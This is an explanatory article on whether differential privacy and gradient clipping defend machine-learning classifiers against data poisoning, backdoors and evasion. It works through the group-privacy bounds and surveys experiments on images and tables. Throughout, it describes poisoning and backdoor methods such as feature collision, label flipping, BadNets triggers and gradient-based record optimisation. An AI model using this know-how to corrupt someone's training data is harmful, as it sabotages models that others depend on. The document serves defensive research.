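# Does differential privacy protect models against attacks on their accuracy? Evidence from images and tables, and what it suggests for graph learning

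## What is an attack on model utility, and what does differential privacy promise?

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee that changing one record in an algorithm's input data barely changes the probability of any output. Researchers devised it for databases of sensitive records, so that a hospital, for example, could publish the average length of stay without exposing any patient. In machine learning, the output is a trained model, and the guarantee limits what the model can reveal about any one training example. Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have deployed DP, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) describes its use in the Spanish-language next-word predictor in Google's phone keyboard.

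The guarantee also interests people who work on security, because an attacker who adds records to a training set can sometimes ruin the resulting model. If no single record can change the model much, an attacker who controls only a few records may not be able to change it much either. Finding out how far that holds takes both proofs and experiments. Whether the guarantee helps against attackers who don't change the training data is a separate question.

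### Attacks that make a model wrong

In the DP literature, "utility" usually means how well a model does its intended job. For a classifier, this is accuracy, the share of inputs it labels correctly. An attack on utility lowers accuracy, either on all inputs or on the ones the attacker cares about.

Attacks on privacy instead aim to learn about the training data. In membership inference, the attacker works out whether a given record was in the training set, and in data reconstruction, the attacker recovers the record itself. Neither has to change the model's predictions. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by NIST, separates privacy attacks from attacks on availability, which make a system useless, and attacks on integrity, which make it produce the outputs the attacker wants. Wrong predictions can serve either of the last two aims,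 so attacks on utility fall under both headings.

Poisoning attacks change the training data, and indiscriminate poisoning does so to lower the model's overall accuracy. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of SpamBayes, a filter that learns which words indicate spam. The attacker sends spam full of words from ordinary correspondence, so the filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam and starts to discard legitimate mail. Label flipping, a cruder method, gives training examples the wrong labels. The attacker may have to mislabel a large share of the data to do much harm, and an operator who watches the model's accuracy will usually notice.

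Targeted poisoning changes the prediction on a few chosen inputs and can leave other predictions unchanged. An attacker who controls the labels can do this easily by inserting several mislabeled examples that resemble the target. Most research therefore studies the harder clean-label setting, in which the attacker supplies the examples and someone else labels them, as when antivirus software labels the files that people submit. In one such method, the feature collision, the attacker slightly alters training images of one class until the network's internal representation of them is close to that of the target image. The trained model then tends to put the target in that class too. Vassilev and colleagues cite a real-world case in which someone caused VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, to misclassify a ransomware family by submitting many similar samples of it.

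A backdoor attack is poisoning that makes the model err only when a chosen trigger appears in the input. In BadNets, the first attack of this kind on image classifiers, Gu and colleagues (2017) added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a target class. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. The attacker has to alter both the training data and the input at prediction time.

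In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves training alone and alters an input to a finished model so that the model errs. For images, the size of the alteration is usually limited, for instance by capping how much any one pixel may change. Projected gradient descent, a standard method, repeatedly computes which small change to each pixel most favours a wrong answer, takes a step in that direction, and brings the image back within the limit. Researchers have also fooled road-sign classifiers by putting black and white stickers on real signs. Criminals seem to use simpler methods. Among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, Apruzzese and colleagues found 100 adversarial examples, made by cropping, masking and blurring.

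What the attacker knows matters as much as what the attacker may change. A white-box attacker knows the model, its training data and its settings, while a black-box attacker can at most send inputs and read the answers. An adaptive attacker also knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, assume a strong attacker of this sort, who sees the whole training set, knows the private learning algorithm and the distribution of its noise, and may add, delete or rewrite up to k records. The attacker knows everything except which random numbers the algorithm will draw. Assuming such a strong attacker is sensible given the field's record. Vassilev and colleagues describe how researchers published many defences against evasion after testing them on weak attacks, and stronger attacks then broke them. Tramèr and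 colleagues alone circumvented thirteen.

### The guarantee

The definition of DP starts from two neighbouring datasets, D and D′, which differ by one unit of protection. For the moment that unit is one training example, present in one dataset and absent from the other. Let M be a randomized training algorithm and S any set of possible trained models. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours and every S,

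Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Under this definition, adding or removing a single record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. Together, ε and δ make up the privacy budget, and smaller values give a stronger guarantee. Ponomareva and colleagues repeat the usual advice to keep δ far below 1/n, where n is the number of records, because an algorithm can meet the definition and still expose each record outright with probability δ, or δn records on average.

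The limit on an attacker's influence grows exponentially with ε. Suppose that training on clean data has a 1% chance of producing a model that misclassifies a particular email, and ignore δ. With ε = 0.1, one extra record can raise that chance to at most 1.1%; with ε = 1, to 2.7%; with ε = 3, to about 20%. With ε = 5 the formula gives 148%, so it sets no limit. Yet Ponomareva and colleagues consider any ε up to 10 a reasonable privacy goal for machine-learning models, though they call only values up to 1 "strong". The keyboard predictor had ε = 8.9. An ε that practitioners accept for privacy may therefore guarantee almost nothing against an attacker, even if the model holds up well in practice.

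The number of changes an attacker makes also depends on how neighbours are defined. Under the definition above, rewriting a record in place counts as two changes, a removal and an addition. Some authors instead define neighbours by replacement, which makes the guarantee roughly twice as strong for the same ε. Two papers that both report ε = 3 may therefore provide different guarantees.

At the other extreme, when ε = δ = 0, the output cannot depend on the data at all. A poisoner could not influence such a model, but the model would be useless because it has learned nothing. Resistance to poisoning is worth having only together with accuracy on clean data, and the noise that increases resistance usually reduces that accuracy.

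### One step of private training

Neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent. At each step the algorithm takes a batch of examples and computes for each a gradient, the vector that shows how to change the model's parameters so as to raise the error on that example most steeply. It then averages the gradients and moves the parameters a little in the opposite direction. DP-SGD, the differentially private version, modifies this in two places. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, gave it the form now standard for deep networks. One step runs as follows:

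1. Sample a batch at random, including each training example independently with a fixed probability.
2. Compute the gradient g of each example in the batch separately.
3. Clip each gradient to norm C, replacing g by g / max(1, ‖g‖/C). A gradient of length C or less stays as it is, and a longer one shrinks to length C without changing direction.
4. Sum the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate.
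5. Divide by the expected batch size and move the parameters against the result.

Suppose a model has two parameters, the limit is C = 1, and a batch contains three examples. Two are ordinary. The third, perhaps written by an attacker, has a gradient fifty times as long that points the other way.

| Example | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary A | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | (0.6, 0.8) |
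| Ordinary B | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Outlier | (−30, −40) | 50 | (−0.6, −0.8) |
| Sum | (−28.6, −38.6) | | (0.8, 0.6) |

Without clipping, the outlier determines the direction of the update. With a learning rate of 0.1, both parameters rise, by 0.95 and 1.29, although the two ordinary examples alone would lower them slightly. With clipping, the outlier exactly cancels example A, and B keeps the sum pointing in the right direction. The attacker would gain nothing by making the gradient five hundred times too long instead of fifty. However, clipping does not detect malicious records. It shortens the outlier's gradient without changing its direction, so a second record like it would cancel B as well.

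The next step adds noise to the sum. With σ = 1, the noise in each coordinate is a random number of typical size 1. If the draw is (0.5, −0.3), the noisy sum is (1.3, 0.3), and the parameters fall by 0.043 and 0.010. That is a lot of noise for three examples. In a batch of several thousand, the ordinary gradients add up while the noise stays the same size, which is one reason private training works better with large batches.

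Clipping alone is not enough because a small difference between two runs after the first step alters every other example's gradient at the second, and over thousands of steps the runs can diverge. Noise blurs the difference at each step, so that either dataset could plausibly have produced the same sequence of updates. The total privacy loss still grows with the number of steps, and an accounting method adds it up. For one setting with σ = 4, 10,000 steps and 1% of the data in each batch, Abadi and colleagues calculated ε ≈ 1.26 with their new method, against 9.34 with the best earlier one. The reported ε is a proven upper bound, so a better proof can lower it without changing the model.

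The standard analysis can also be too optimistic. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, point out that the usual proofs cover the noisy sum but omit the division in step 5. If the divisor depends on the size of the dataset or of the sampled batch, one extra record slightly changes the spread of the noise, and an observer who sees many coordinates can detect the change. They audited four implementations and measured more leakage than the standard analysis allows. Dividing by a constant chosen independently of the data would not weaken the guarantee, because DP still holds after any processing of the output that does not use the data again.

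All of this describes central DP, in which a trusted party holds the raw data and adds noise during training. In local DP, each user adds noise to their data before sending it.

### From one record to an attacker

The privacy guarantee also applies to poisoning, because the inequality holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets, including a pair in which the extra record is the most damaging one anybody could write. Abadi and colleagues even allowed for an adversary who controls all the training data except the record under protection. Ma and colleagues asked instead how much harm the attacker's own records can do. A few poisoned records can do little, but the protection weakens as their number grows, through a property called group privacy. Vassilev and colleagues say that the defence follows directly from the definition, though they warn of the loss in accuracy. Goldblum and colleagues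 more cautiously describe "a degree of resistance".

The same argument applies to backdoors, even though the trigger appears only at prediction time. Computing the model's answer to a fixed input that contains the trigger is further processing of the trained model, so adding one poisoned record to the training set can change the probability of any given answer by at most the permitted factor.

The definition of differential privacy (DP) does not cover evasion, because it compares models trained on two datasets, D and D′, while an evasion attacker changes the input to a single trained model. For example, a classifier that answers "yes" when an input's first number exceeds its second will accept (0.51, 0.50) and reject (0.49, 0.50), even if it was trained with a tiny ε. DP does limit how much one training record can change the chance that training produces an easily fooled model, but that chance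 may be close to 100% with or without the record.

Clipping and noise could still affect evasion indirectly by changing the kind of function the model learns, but only experiments can show whether they make evasion easier or harder. A defence can also apply the mathematics of DP to the test input itself. Ma and colleagues mention earlier defences of this type and note as a drawback that the classifier has to randomize its predictions, whereas a defence against poisoning needs randomness only during training.

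### Euclidean data

Most of the evidence on these questions comes from images and tables. Both are Euclidean data, in which each example is a separate vector, a list of numbers such as pixel brightnesses or the values in a spreadsheet row. This makes it easy to measure how far an attacker has moved an input, as the distance between the original vector and the altered one.

Keeping examples separate matters more for privacy. Ponomareva and colleagues note that the standard methods treat the training data as a collection of independent instances, and that the guarantee for an example weakens if the data contains copies of it. In the table above, deleting the outlier removes one row and leaves the other two gradients unchanged, so clipping each row to length C bounds each record's influence on the step. Even with images, batch normalization can break this separation. This common network layer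 rescales each example using statistics of the whole batch, so private training has to adjust or replace it. A graph neural network mixes examples by design, combining each node's features with those of its neighbours, so altering one node can change many gradients at once.

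## How much poisoning does the privacy definition rule out?

An attacker who controls k records can make k changes to the training data, and the limits on the individual changes multiply. Line up the datasets D₀, D₁, …, Dₖ, where D₀ is the clean data, Dₖ is the poisoned data, and each dataset differs from the one before it by a single record. When δ = 0, a case known as pure DP, each step can raise the probability of any set S of trained models by a factor of at most e^ε. Over k steps this gives

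Pr[M(Dₖ) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S].

Group privacy extends the differential privacy guarantee from one changed record to k. The extended guarantee is no stronger than the guarantee for one record at a privacy budget of kε, so it weakens exponentially as the attacker controls more records.

### From probabilities to error rates

Group privacy limits probabilities, whereas the victim of an attack cares about errors. Ma and colleagues bridge the gap with a standard identity: the average of a quantity between 0 and 1 equals the area under the curve that gives, for each threshold a, the probability that the quantity exceeds a. Let err(D) be the error rate of a model trained on D, averaged over the random choices made in training. Then

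err(D) = ∫₀¹ Pr[error of M(D) > a] da.

For each a, the models whose error exceeds a form a set S, so group privacy applies. Poisoning can raise the curve at every point by a factor of at most e^(kε), and the area under it by no more than that:

err(Dₖ) ≤ e^(kε) · err(D₀).

The argument makes no assumption about the type of model, the attacker's computing power or the way the attacker chose the records.

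Ma and colleagues state the result for any attacker who wants to make some cost small. The cost might be the squared distance between the trained model's parameters and those of a model the attacker would prefer, or the loss on certain inputs when they carry the attacker's chosen labels. Let J(D) be the average cost after training on D. If the cost is never negative, the same argument with D₀ and Dₖ exchanged gives

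J(Dₖ) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(D₀).

Under pure DP, the attacker can therefore never reduce the cost to zero unless it was zero to begin with. An attacker who only wants to cause errors can use the negative of the loss as the cost. J is then negative, and the limit becomes J(Dₖ) ≥ e^(kε) · J(D₀), which is the bound on the error rate with the sign reversed.

The bound also implies that an attacker must change at least (1/ε) ln τ records to divide a non-negative cost by τ. At ε = 0.1, halving the cost takes at least 7 records and cutting it tenfold takes at least 24. At ε = 1, the minimums are 1 and 3. Because the minimum grows with the logarithm of τ, each further tenfold cut requires only about the same number of additional records.

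DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise, for which δ is above zero, so it needs the (ε, δ) version. Each changed record now gives err(Dᵢ) ≤ e^ε · err(Dᵢ₋₁) + δ. After two records the bound is e^(2ε) · err(D₀) + e^ε · δ + δ, and after k records the δ terms form a geometric series:

err(Dₖ) ≤ e^(kε) · err(D₀) + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

For a loss that can reach C̄ instead of 1, C̄δ takes the place of δ. The loss must have some such ceiling, because an event of probability δ could otherwise do unlimited harm. (Readers who check the published proof will find e^(−ε) in several intermediate lines for negative costs where e^ε belongs. The theorem itself is correct.)

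The extra term is small when the attacker has few records. With ε = 0.1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and ten poisoned records, it adds less than 0.02 percentage points to the error bound. With the same δ but ε = 0.001 and a thousand poisoned records, the multiplier e^(kε) is unchanged, but the extra term is 1.7 percentage points. For an attacker with a target, the extra term means that the bound no longer excludes a cost of zero once the attacker has enough records. If ε = 0.1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and the clean cost is half its maximum, 86 records are enough.

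### What the bound allows in practice

Ignoring δ, if a private model has a clean error of 5%, ε = 0.1 and the attacker controls ten records, the error can rise to at most 5% × e ≈ 13.6%. With ε = 1, the multiplier for the same ten records is e¹⁰, about 22,000, so the bound is far above 100%. Applying the lower bound to accuracy instead guarantees only that at least 0.004% of predictions stay correct.

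| ε | Highest error with 1 poisoned record | Highest error with 10 | Records at which the bound reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.1% | 5.5% | 300 |
| 0.1 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 30 |
| 1 | 13.6% | no limit | 3 |
| 3 | no limit | no limit | 1 |
| 8.9 | no limit | no limit | 1 |

The last row shows the keyboard predictor's privacy budget. Even at ε = 1, the upper end of what Ponomareva and colleagues call strong privacy, the definition doesn't limit the error that three poisoned records can cause. These counts assume that each poisoned record is one change, but rewriting a record in place can count as two.

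Research on poisoning often assumes that the attacker controls a percentage of the data. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, so 1% is 500 records. To guarantee that poisoning 500 records raises a 5% error to no more than 13.6%, ε would have to be 0.002. In a dataset of a million records, 1% is 10,000 records, and the same guarantee would require an ε of 0.0001. The bound is therefore harder to use on larger datasets if the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the records, but easier if the attacker controls a fixed number.

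The privacy definition permits nearly all of the damage that this loose bound allows, so a better proof could not tighten the bound much. For example, suppose a learner picks one of two models, one always right and one always wrong, and each record that votes for the wrong model multiplies the odds of picking it by e^ε. This learner satisfies pure DP. If the odds start at 1 to 19, its error without poisoning is 5%. Ten poisoned votes raise the error to 12.5% at ε = 0.1 and to 99.9% at ε = 1. Real learners may hold up far better, and the attacks that Ma and colleagues tried did less damage than the theory allows. But any protection beyond the bound has to come from the particular algorithm or data rather than from the definition.

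The bound is also relative to the private model's own clean error, which the noise may already have raised. Suppose a model trained without privacy has an error of 5%, and enough noise to reach ε = 0.1 raises it to 30%. Under the bound, ten poisoned records could then raise the private model's error to 82%. This limit is calculated from the 30% error, although the operator gave up a model with 5% error to get the guarantee.

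### Whether a small enough ε is affordable

Simple statistics can stay fairly accurate even with a tiny ε. Adding noise of typical size 1/(nε) is enough to release the average of n numbers between 0 and 1 under pure DP. With 50,000 numbers and ε = 0.002, that is 0.01. An attacker who replaces 1% of the numbers can also shift the average by 0.01, so the defence reduces accuracy about as much as the attack does.

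Neural networks are much harder, because training releases thousands of noisy updates, each with a coordinate for every parameter. In *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, Ertan and van Dijk (2026) derive a minimum noise level for one pass through shuffled data in M updates. They assume the usual worst-case adversary, who sees every update, knows the clipped gradients of all records but one, and tries to tell whether the remaining record was included. That record enters only one update, where it can shift the result by up to 1/σ standard deviations of the noise. The adversary looks at the largest of the M values. Noise alone produces a maximum of about √(2 ln M) standard deviations, so a larger shift tends to reveal the record.

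The theorem therefore implies that either σ is at least 1/√(2 ln M) or the adversary does much better than guessing. Guessing gives false-positive and false-negative rates that add up to 100%. With 390 updates and noise below the threshold, the adversary can reduce that sum to about 56%. The threshold falls very slowly as M grows, so a larger dataset does little to lower it.

In their experiments, training with noise at the threshold already lowered accuracy substantially. On CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 images, where the threshold is σ ≈ 0.29, ten passes through the data gave 80.1% accuracy without clipping or noise and 40.4% with both, so the error tripled. Yet the guarantee still set no useful limit on what one poisoned record could do, because the privacy budget ε was at least 19.5 after one pass and at least 103.7 after ten.

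Some of this loss is avoidable. Ertan and van Dijk kept most training settings as tuned for noiseless training and did not try to maximize accuracy. With batches of 512 and slightly more noise, accuracy after ten passes fell only from 70.5% to 59.8%. Ertan and van Dijk also stress that their result does not make private learning infeasible. It concerns the accuracy lost to a strong worst-case guarantee, and resistance to poisoning needs a far stronger guarantee than those they examined.

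In the setting described earlier, Abadi and colleagues obtained ε ≈ 1.26 with σ = 4 and batches that each held 1% of the data. The noise required grows roughly in inverse proportion to ε, so ε = 0.002 would take σ of about 2,500. With 50,000 images, each batch has 500, and their clipped gradients sum to a vector of length at most 500C. The noise in each coordinate would typically be five times that. The noise partly averages out over many steps, but a network with millions of parameters would probably still learn very little. DP-SGD does not currently seem able to train an accurate model on a dataset of this size at the budgets that make the bound useful against 1% poisoning.

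### Private and robust estimators

Statisticians studied corrupted data long before anyone defined DP, and their results suggest that the bound on average error understates how well private algorithms can withstand poisoning. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024) surveys the field through the problem of estimating a mean. In the strong contamination model, an adversary inspects n samples from a well-behaved distribution and replaces a fraction η of them with any values. The ordinary average fails because a single extreme value can move it any distance. For normally distributed numbers with variance 1, the median stays within about 1/√n + η of the true mean, up to a constant factor, and no estimator can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The first term is ordinary sampling error, and the second is the error from contamination. Contamination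 adds a fixed amount to the error here, whereas it multiplies the error in the bound of Ma and colleagues.

The problem is harder when each sample has d numbers. Tukey's generalization of the median keeps the error from contamination at about η, but computing it is intractable when d is large. With simpler substitutes, this error grows with √d. In 2016, researchers found the first efficient algorithm that keeps the error from contamination independent of d, at about η√(ln(1/η)).

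Dwork and Lei (2009), in *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics*, observed that robust estimators are a good starting point for private ones, because both must change little when a few records change. But a robust estimator has to be stable on typical data, while a private one has to be stable on every dataset. For example, if half of the data are zeros and half are ones, changing one record can move the median from 0 to 1. To handle such cases, their method, propose-test-release, first proposes a limit on how far one record can move the estimate. It then measures, with added noise, how many records would have to change before the limit failed. If the number is large, it releases the estimate with noise proportional to the limit. Otherwise, it gives no answer.

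Two groups later independently found a general way to turn robust estimators into private ones: Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, and Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023), in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*. For each candidate answer, the method counts how many records, at minimum, would have to change for the robust estimator to produce roughly that answer. It then picks a candidate at random, with a probability that falls exponentially with ε times this count. Changing one record changes each count by at most one, which makes the choice private. Because the original estimator is robust, badly wrong answers have high counts, so the method rarely picks them.

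Hopkins and colleagues made this efficient for the mean and covariance of normally distributed data. Their algorithms are private and tolerate corruption of any fraction η of the data below some fixed constant. Given enough samples, the error is at most α + Õ(η), where α is the accuracy the user asks for and Õ hides logarithmic factors. A defender would want this kind of guarantee against an attacker who controls 1% of the data. The number of samples required grows in proportion to d for the mean and to d² for the covariance. The algorithms come from robust statistics and do not resemble DP-SGD.

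The opposite conversion applies to any private algorithm. *Privacy Induces Robustness* (Georgiev and Hopkins, 2022) starts with a set of acceptable outputs and the probability β that the algorithm's output falls outside that set on clean data. Group privacy then bounds this probability on poisoned data. The mathematics is the same as before, but β can be far smaller than an average error. Suppose DP-SGD with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ yields a model with more than 10% error only once in a million runs on clean data. By the (ε, δ) inequality, ten poisoned records can raise that probability to at most 3.5%. The bound on average error gave no limit for the same ε and number of poisoned records.

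The less often an algorithm fails, the more corruption it can withstand in this way. The tolerated fraction is of the order of the smaller of ln(1/β)/(εn) and ln(1/δ)/(εn + ln n). To withstand 500 poisoned images out of 50,000 at ε = 1, both β and δ must be below about 10⁻²¹⁷. With the more usual δ = 10⁻⁶, protection extends to only about a dozen records, however reliable the algorithm is. Running the algorithm repeatedly and combining the results would make failures rarer, but each run uses up more of the privacy budget. Georgiev and Hopkins note that the best private estimators for many basic problems nevertheless fail rarely enough to withstand corruption of a constant fraction of the data.

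The demand for a tiny δ reflects a real limit on what (ε, δ)-DP guarantees. Ben-David, Bie and colleagues (2024), in *Distribution Learnability and Robustness*, studied which families of probability distributions an algorithm can learn from samples. If some algorithm can learn a family under pure DP, then some algorithm can also learn it when an adversary adds and removes a fraction of the data. Under (ε, δ)-DP with any positive δ, that holds for additions but can fail for removals. Their counterexample is a family in which each distribution often produces one special value that identifies it. A learner can find this value privately because many records contain it, but if an adversary removes those records, no finite sample is enough to learn the distribution.

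Researchers continue to use the conversions in both directions. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) builds private estimators from robust ones and carries limits on robust estimation over to private estimation. *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (2026) applies group privacy to batches of data, one from each person. If an algorithm in that setting fails with probability about e^(−m), and δ is also exponentially small in m, it tolerates corruption of a fraction of about m/(nε) of the batches.

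Asi and colleagues proved that estimating a single number privately is nearly the same problem as estimating it robustly. The best error under pure ε-DP equals, up to a constant factor, the best error when an adversary corrupts about (ln n)/(nε) of the n records. In d dimensions, the match loosens by a factor of about d. Their method for making a robust estimator private also requires that estimator to withstand corruption of at least d/(nε) of the records, ignoring logarithmic factors. For a network with ten million parameters, 50,000 records and ε = 1, that is 200 times the whole dataset.

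The theorems about means and covariances also assume that the clean data come from a well-behaved distribution with one true parameter to find. A deep network has no such parameter, since very different weights can classify equally well. The theorem of Georgiev and Hopkins does cover DP-SGD, because "acceptable" can simply mean a low test error. But applying it requires knowing β, the probability that DP-SGD produces an unacceptable model on clean data, and no one has proved that β is small enough. A thousand training runs without a failure would suggest only that β is below roughly one in a thousand. At ε = 1, even with δ = 0, that would rule out certain failure against only six or seven poisoned records.

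## Does private training resist poisoning in image and tabular experiments?

A private model may resist poisoning far better than group privacy guarantees it will, because an attack succeeds only if the attacker finds damaging records and the learner responds to them. Ma and colleagues tested this with what they believed were the first poisoning attacks designed for private learners.

### Attacks on simple private learners

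They targeted two methods simpler than DP-SGD, both of which fit linear models and add noise only once. Output perturbation trains the model as usual and then adds a random vector to its parameters. Objective perturbation draws a random vector b before training and adds b·θ to the quantity that training minimizes, where θ is the parameter vector. This shifts the minimum in a random direction.

To poison such a learner well, the attacker needs to know how the finished model would move if one training record moved. Calculus gives the answer, because training ends where the gradient of the whole objective is zero. Write that condition as f(θ, z) = 0, where z is the record in question. If z changes slightly, θ has to change so that f stays at zero, which gives

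∂θ/∂z = −(∂f/∂θ)⁻¹ · ∂f/∂z.

The attacker does not know which b the learner will draw, so they draw their own. They train a model with that b, use the formula to find the small shift in each poisoned record that best serves their goal, make the shift, and repeat with a new b. After each step, they scale back any record that falls outside the range of plausible data. The attacker must also choose which k records to alter. The method that generally worked best first let every record move, with a penalty on movement, and then picked the k that had moved furthest.

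Ma and colleagues tested poisoning attacks on differentially private models using 317 synthetic points and two public tables. One table had six measurements for each of 310 orthopaedic patients. The attacker wanted a logistic regression model with ε = 0.1 to classify ten similar patients with abnormal vertebrae as normal. Altering up to 100 records brought the average loss on the false labels below 0.69, the loss of a model that gives both labels even odds. The other table described 1,598 red wines. The attacker wanted a ridge regression model, a form of linear regression, with ε = 1 to give one of the worst wines a high quality score. Altering 100 records, 6.3% of the data, clearly reduced the loss the attacker was trying to minimize. On the synthetic points, altering only ten records achieved little.

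Ma and colleagues suggested that the attack may always have fallen short of the bound because the bound ignores how the particular learner works, or because their attack was too weak. The size of the gap doesn't show which explanation is right, because the bound is very loose at these settings. With 100 altered records and ε = 0.1, it allows the attacker to reduce the cost by a factor of up to about 22,000, and in the wine experiment it allows a factor of up to e¹⁰⁰.

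The attack became more effective when ε rose from 0.1 to 0.5, as one would expect if noise obstructs the attacker. But part of that effect may be trivial, because when an attacker wants the model to have particular parameters, noise increases the average squared distance from them whether or not anyone has poisoned the data.

These experiments also don't show how much harm the noise prevented, or whether it took away more accuracy than it saved. Ma and colleagues reported the value of the attacker's cost function instead of the model's accuracy, and they did not attack the same learners without noise. A regularized linear model with a few parameters may be hard for an attacker to change even without noise.

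### Clipping against flipped labels and repeated images

In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) started by examining gradients rather than the privacy guarantee. They used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale photographs of clothing. In one test, they overlaid images of coats on images of dresses and kept the label "dress". The poisoned images produced larger gradients than clean ones, pointing in roughly the opposite direction. In another test, they added a white square to 1% of the images and labelled them "coat". The poisoned gradients were again much larger at first, but the difference faded as the model learned to associate the square with that label.

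If poisoned gradients are unusually large, clipping should weaken them more than it weakens clean ones. Hong and colleagues therefore used DP-SGD as a ready-made way to limit gradient size. They did not calculate ε, and many of their settings used little or no noise.

The indiscriminate poisoning experiment used logistic regression, trained on 10,800 images, to tell dresses from coats. The attacker added up to 4,320 more images, or 40% of the clean total. When these had randomly flipped labels, the ordinary model's accuracy fell by 2.8% of its clean value. The drop was smallest, at 1.1%, with gradients clipped at C = 4 and no added noise, a setting that gives no privacy guarantee. Adding noise to the clipped gradients made the drop larger.

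Clipping more than halved the accuracy lost to poisoning, but the loss was already small. The model was about 80% accurate, so clipping prevented a drop of only a little over one percentage point. It's also unclear whether Hong and colleagues measured the clipped model's drop from its own clean accuracy or from the ordinary model's. If they used its own, clipping is worthwhile only if it lowers accuracy by less than that amount when there is no attack.

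The defence failed against a stronger attack from Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017). At the same 40% poisoning level, the ordinary model lost 17.8% of its accuracy, and a model with clipping at C = 2 lost 21.7%. Neither looser clipping nor noise helped.

The poison in this attack was 3,970 copies of a single coat image and 350 copies of two dress images. The model learned these first, classifying over 90% of the poison as the attacker wanted and less than 80% of the clean training images correctly. Even after clipping, thousands of identical gradients add up. Hong and colleagues call the attack unrealistic, and an operator could defeat this version by deleting duplicates. An attacker might then vary the copies slightly, but Hong and colleagues did not test this.

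### One poisoned record or several

The results were better against targeted attacks with a single poisoned record. The attacker knew the model and used a feature collision, adding one correctly labelled example when the operator retrained the model. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 46.6% of targets for logistic regression on Purchase-100, a table of shopping records, and on 50% for a small image network on CIFAR-10. The table shows the results with DP-SGD, where "Accuracy lost" is relative to the undefended model.

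| Data and model | Success with clipping only | Accuracy lost | Success with clipping and noise | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100, logistic regression | 9.3% | under 10% | 9.0% | under 10% |
| Fashion-MNIST, small network | 1.3% | 4% | 0% | under 10% |
| CIFAR-10, image network | 21.0% | 48% | 21.2% | 15% |

On Purchase-100, DP-SGD cut the average ratio of poisoned to clean gradient length from 7.5 to 1.1, so clipping worked as Hong and colleagues intended. The CIFAR-10 result with clipping alone is less encouraging, since that model lost nearly half its accuracy and may have resisted the poison mainly because it had learned little from any image.

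When the attacker could add several records, clipping alone no longer stopped the attack. On Purchase-100, success stayed above 94% at every clipping norm tested. Clipping did make the attack somewhat harder, raising the average number of records the attacker needed from 1.1 to 5.4, and it reduced accuracy by only about 1%.

Heavy noise largely stopped the targeted attack. With a noise multiplier of 0.4, attack success on logistic regression fell to 7.1%, but the model lost 75% of its accuracy. A small neural network needed a multiplier of 1.0 to reduce attack success to zero, and it lost 61% of its accuracy. A targeted attack leaves nearly all other predictions intact, so this defence causes far more errors than the attack would. Hong and colleagues blame the constant amount of noise. Clean gradients shrink as the model learns, while the noise stays the same size and eventually outweighs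 them. They suggest reducing the noise as the gradients shrink, but note that this would give up the privacy guarantee.

### Whether the privacy does the work

Oprea and Jagielski (2021), in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, argued that earlier work had credited privacy with an effect that came from robust training. They also objected to the usual comparison, which Ma and colleagues had made, between private models trained on poisoned data and on clean data. An operator choosing a defence needs to compare the private model with the ordinary model it would replace.

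Their measure of vulnerability makes this comparison for a single target. Let a be the target's loss under an ordinary model trained on clean data, b its loss under an ordinary model trained on poisoned data, and c its loss under the defended model trained on poisoned data. Then

V = (c − a) / (b − a).

V is 0 for a perfect defence and 1 for no defence. A value above 1 means the defence leaves the target worse off than having none. A second measure, "friendly fire", is the probability that the defence raises the loss on other inputs by more than a set amount.

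Oprea and Jagielski trained logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 5s in MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. For each target, the attacker replaced five training images with mislabeled copies of the target. They first tested objective perturbation because it becomes ordinary training as ε grows, which isolates the effect of privacy. They then tested gradient descent with clipping and no noise.

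| Training method | Clean accuracy | Median V |
|---|---|---|
| Objective perturbation, ε = 0.5 | 91.4% | 27.3 |
| Objective perturbation, ε = 1 | 94.9% | 16.5 |
| Objective perturbation, ε = 2 | 97.2% | 9.2 |
| Clipping only, C = 0.05 | 88.0% | 5.7 |
| Clipping only, C = 0.1 | 93.0% | 1.95 |
| Clipping only, C = 0.2 | 94.7% | 0.24 |
| Clipping only, C = 0.4 | 95.3% | 0.94 |

Ordinary training reached 100% accuracy in the comparison with objective perturbation and 95.7% in the comparison with clipping. Every private model had a median V far above 1, and stronger privacy made it worse. Stronger privacy also raised the median on synthetic data, from 1.16 at ε = 2 to 4.32 at ε = 0.5.

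V counts all of the target's extra loss, including the part that the noise would have caused without any attack, so these numbers do not mean that privacy gave the attacker more power. Five bad images barely change a model trained on thousands of good ones, so b − a is tiny. For example, if the poison raises an ordinary model's loss on the target from 0.10 to 0.11, and the noise alone raises it to 0.37, V is 27 even when the poison has no effect on the private model.

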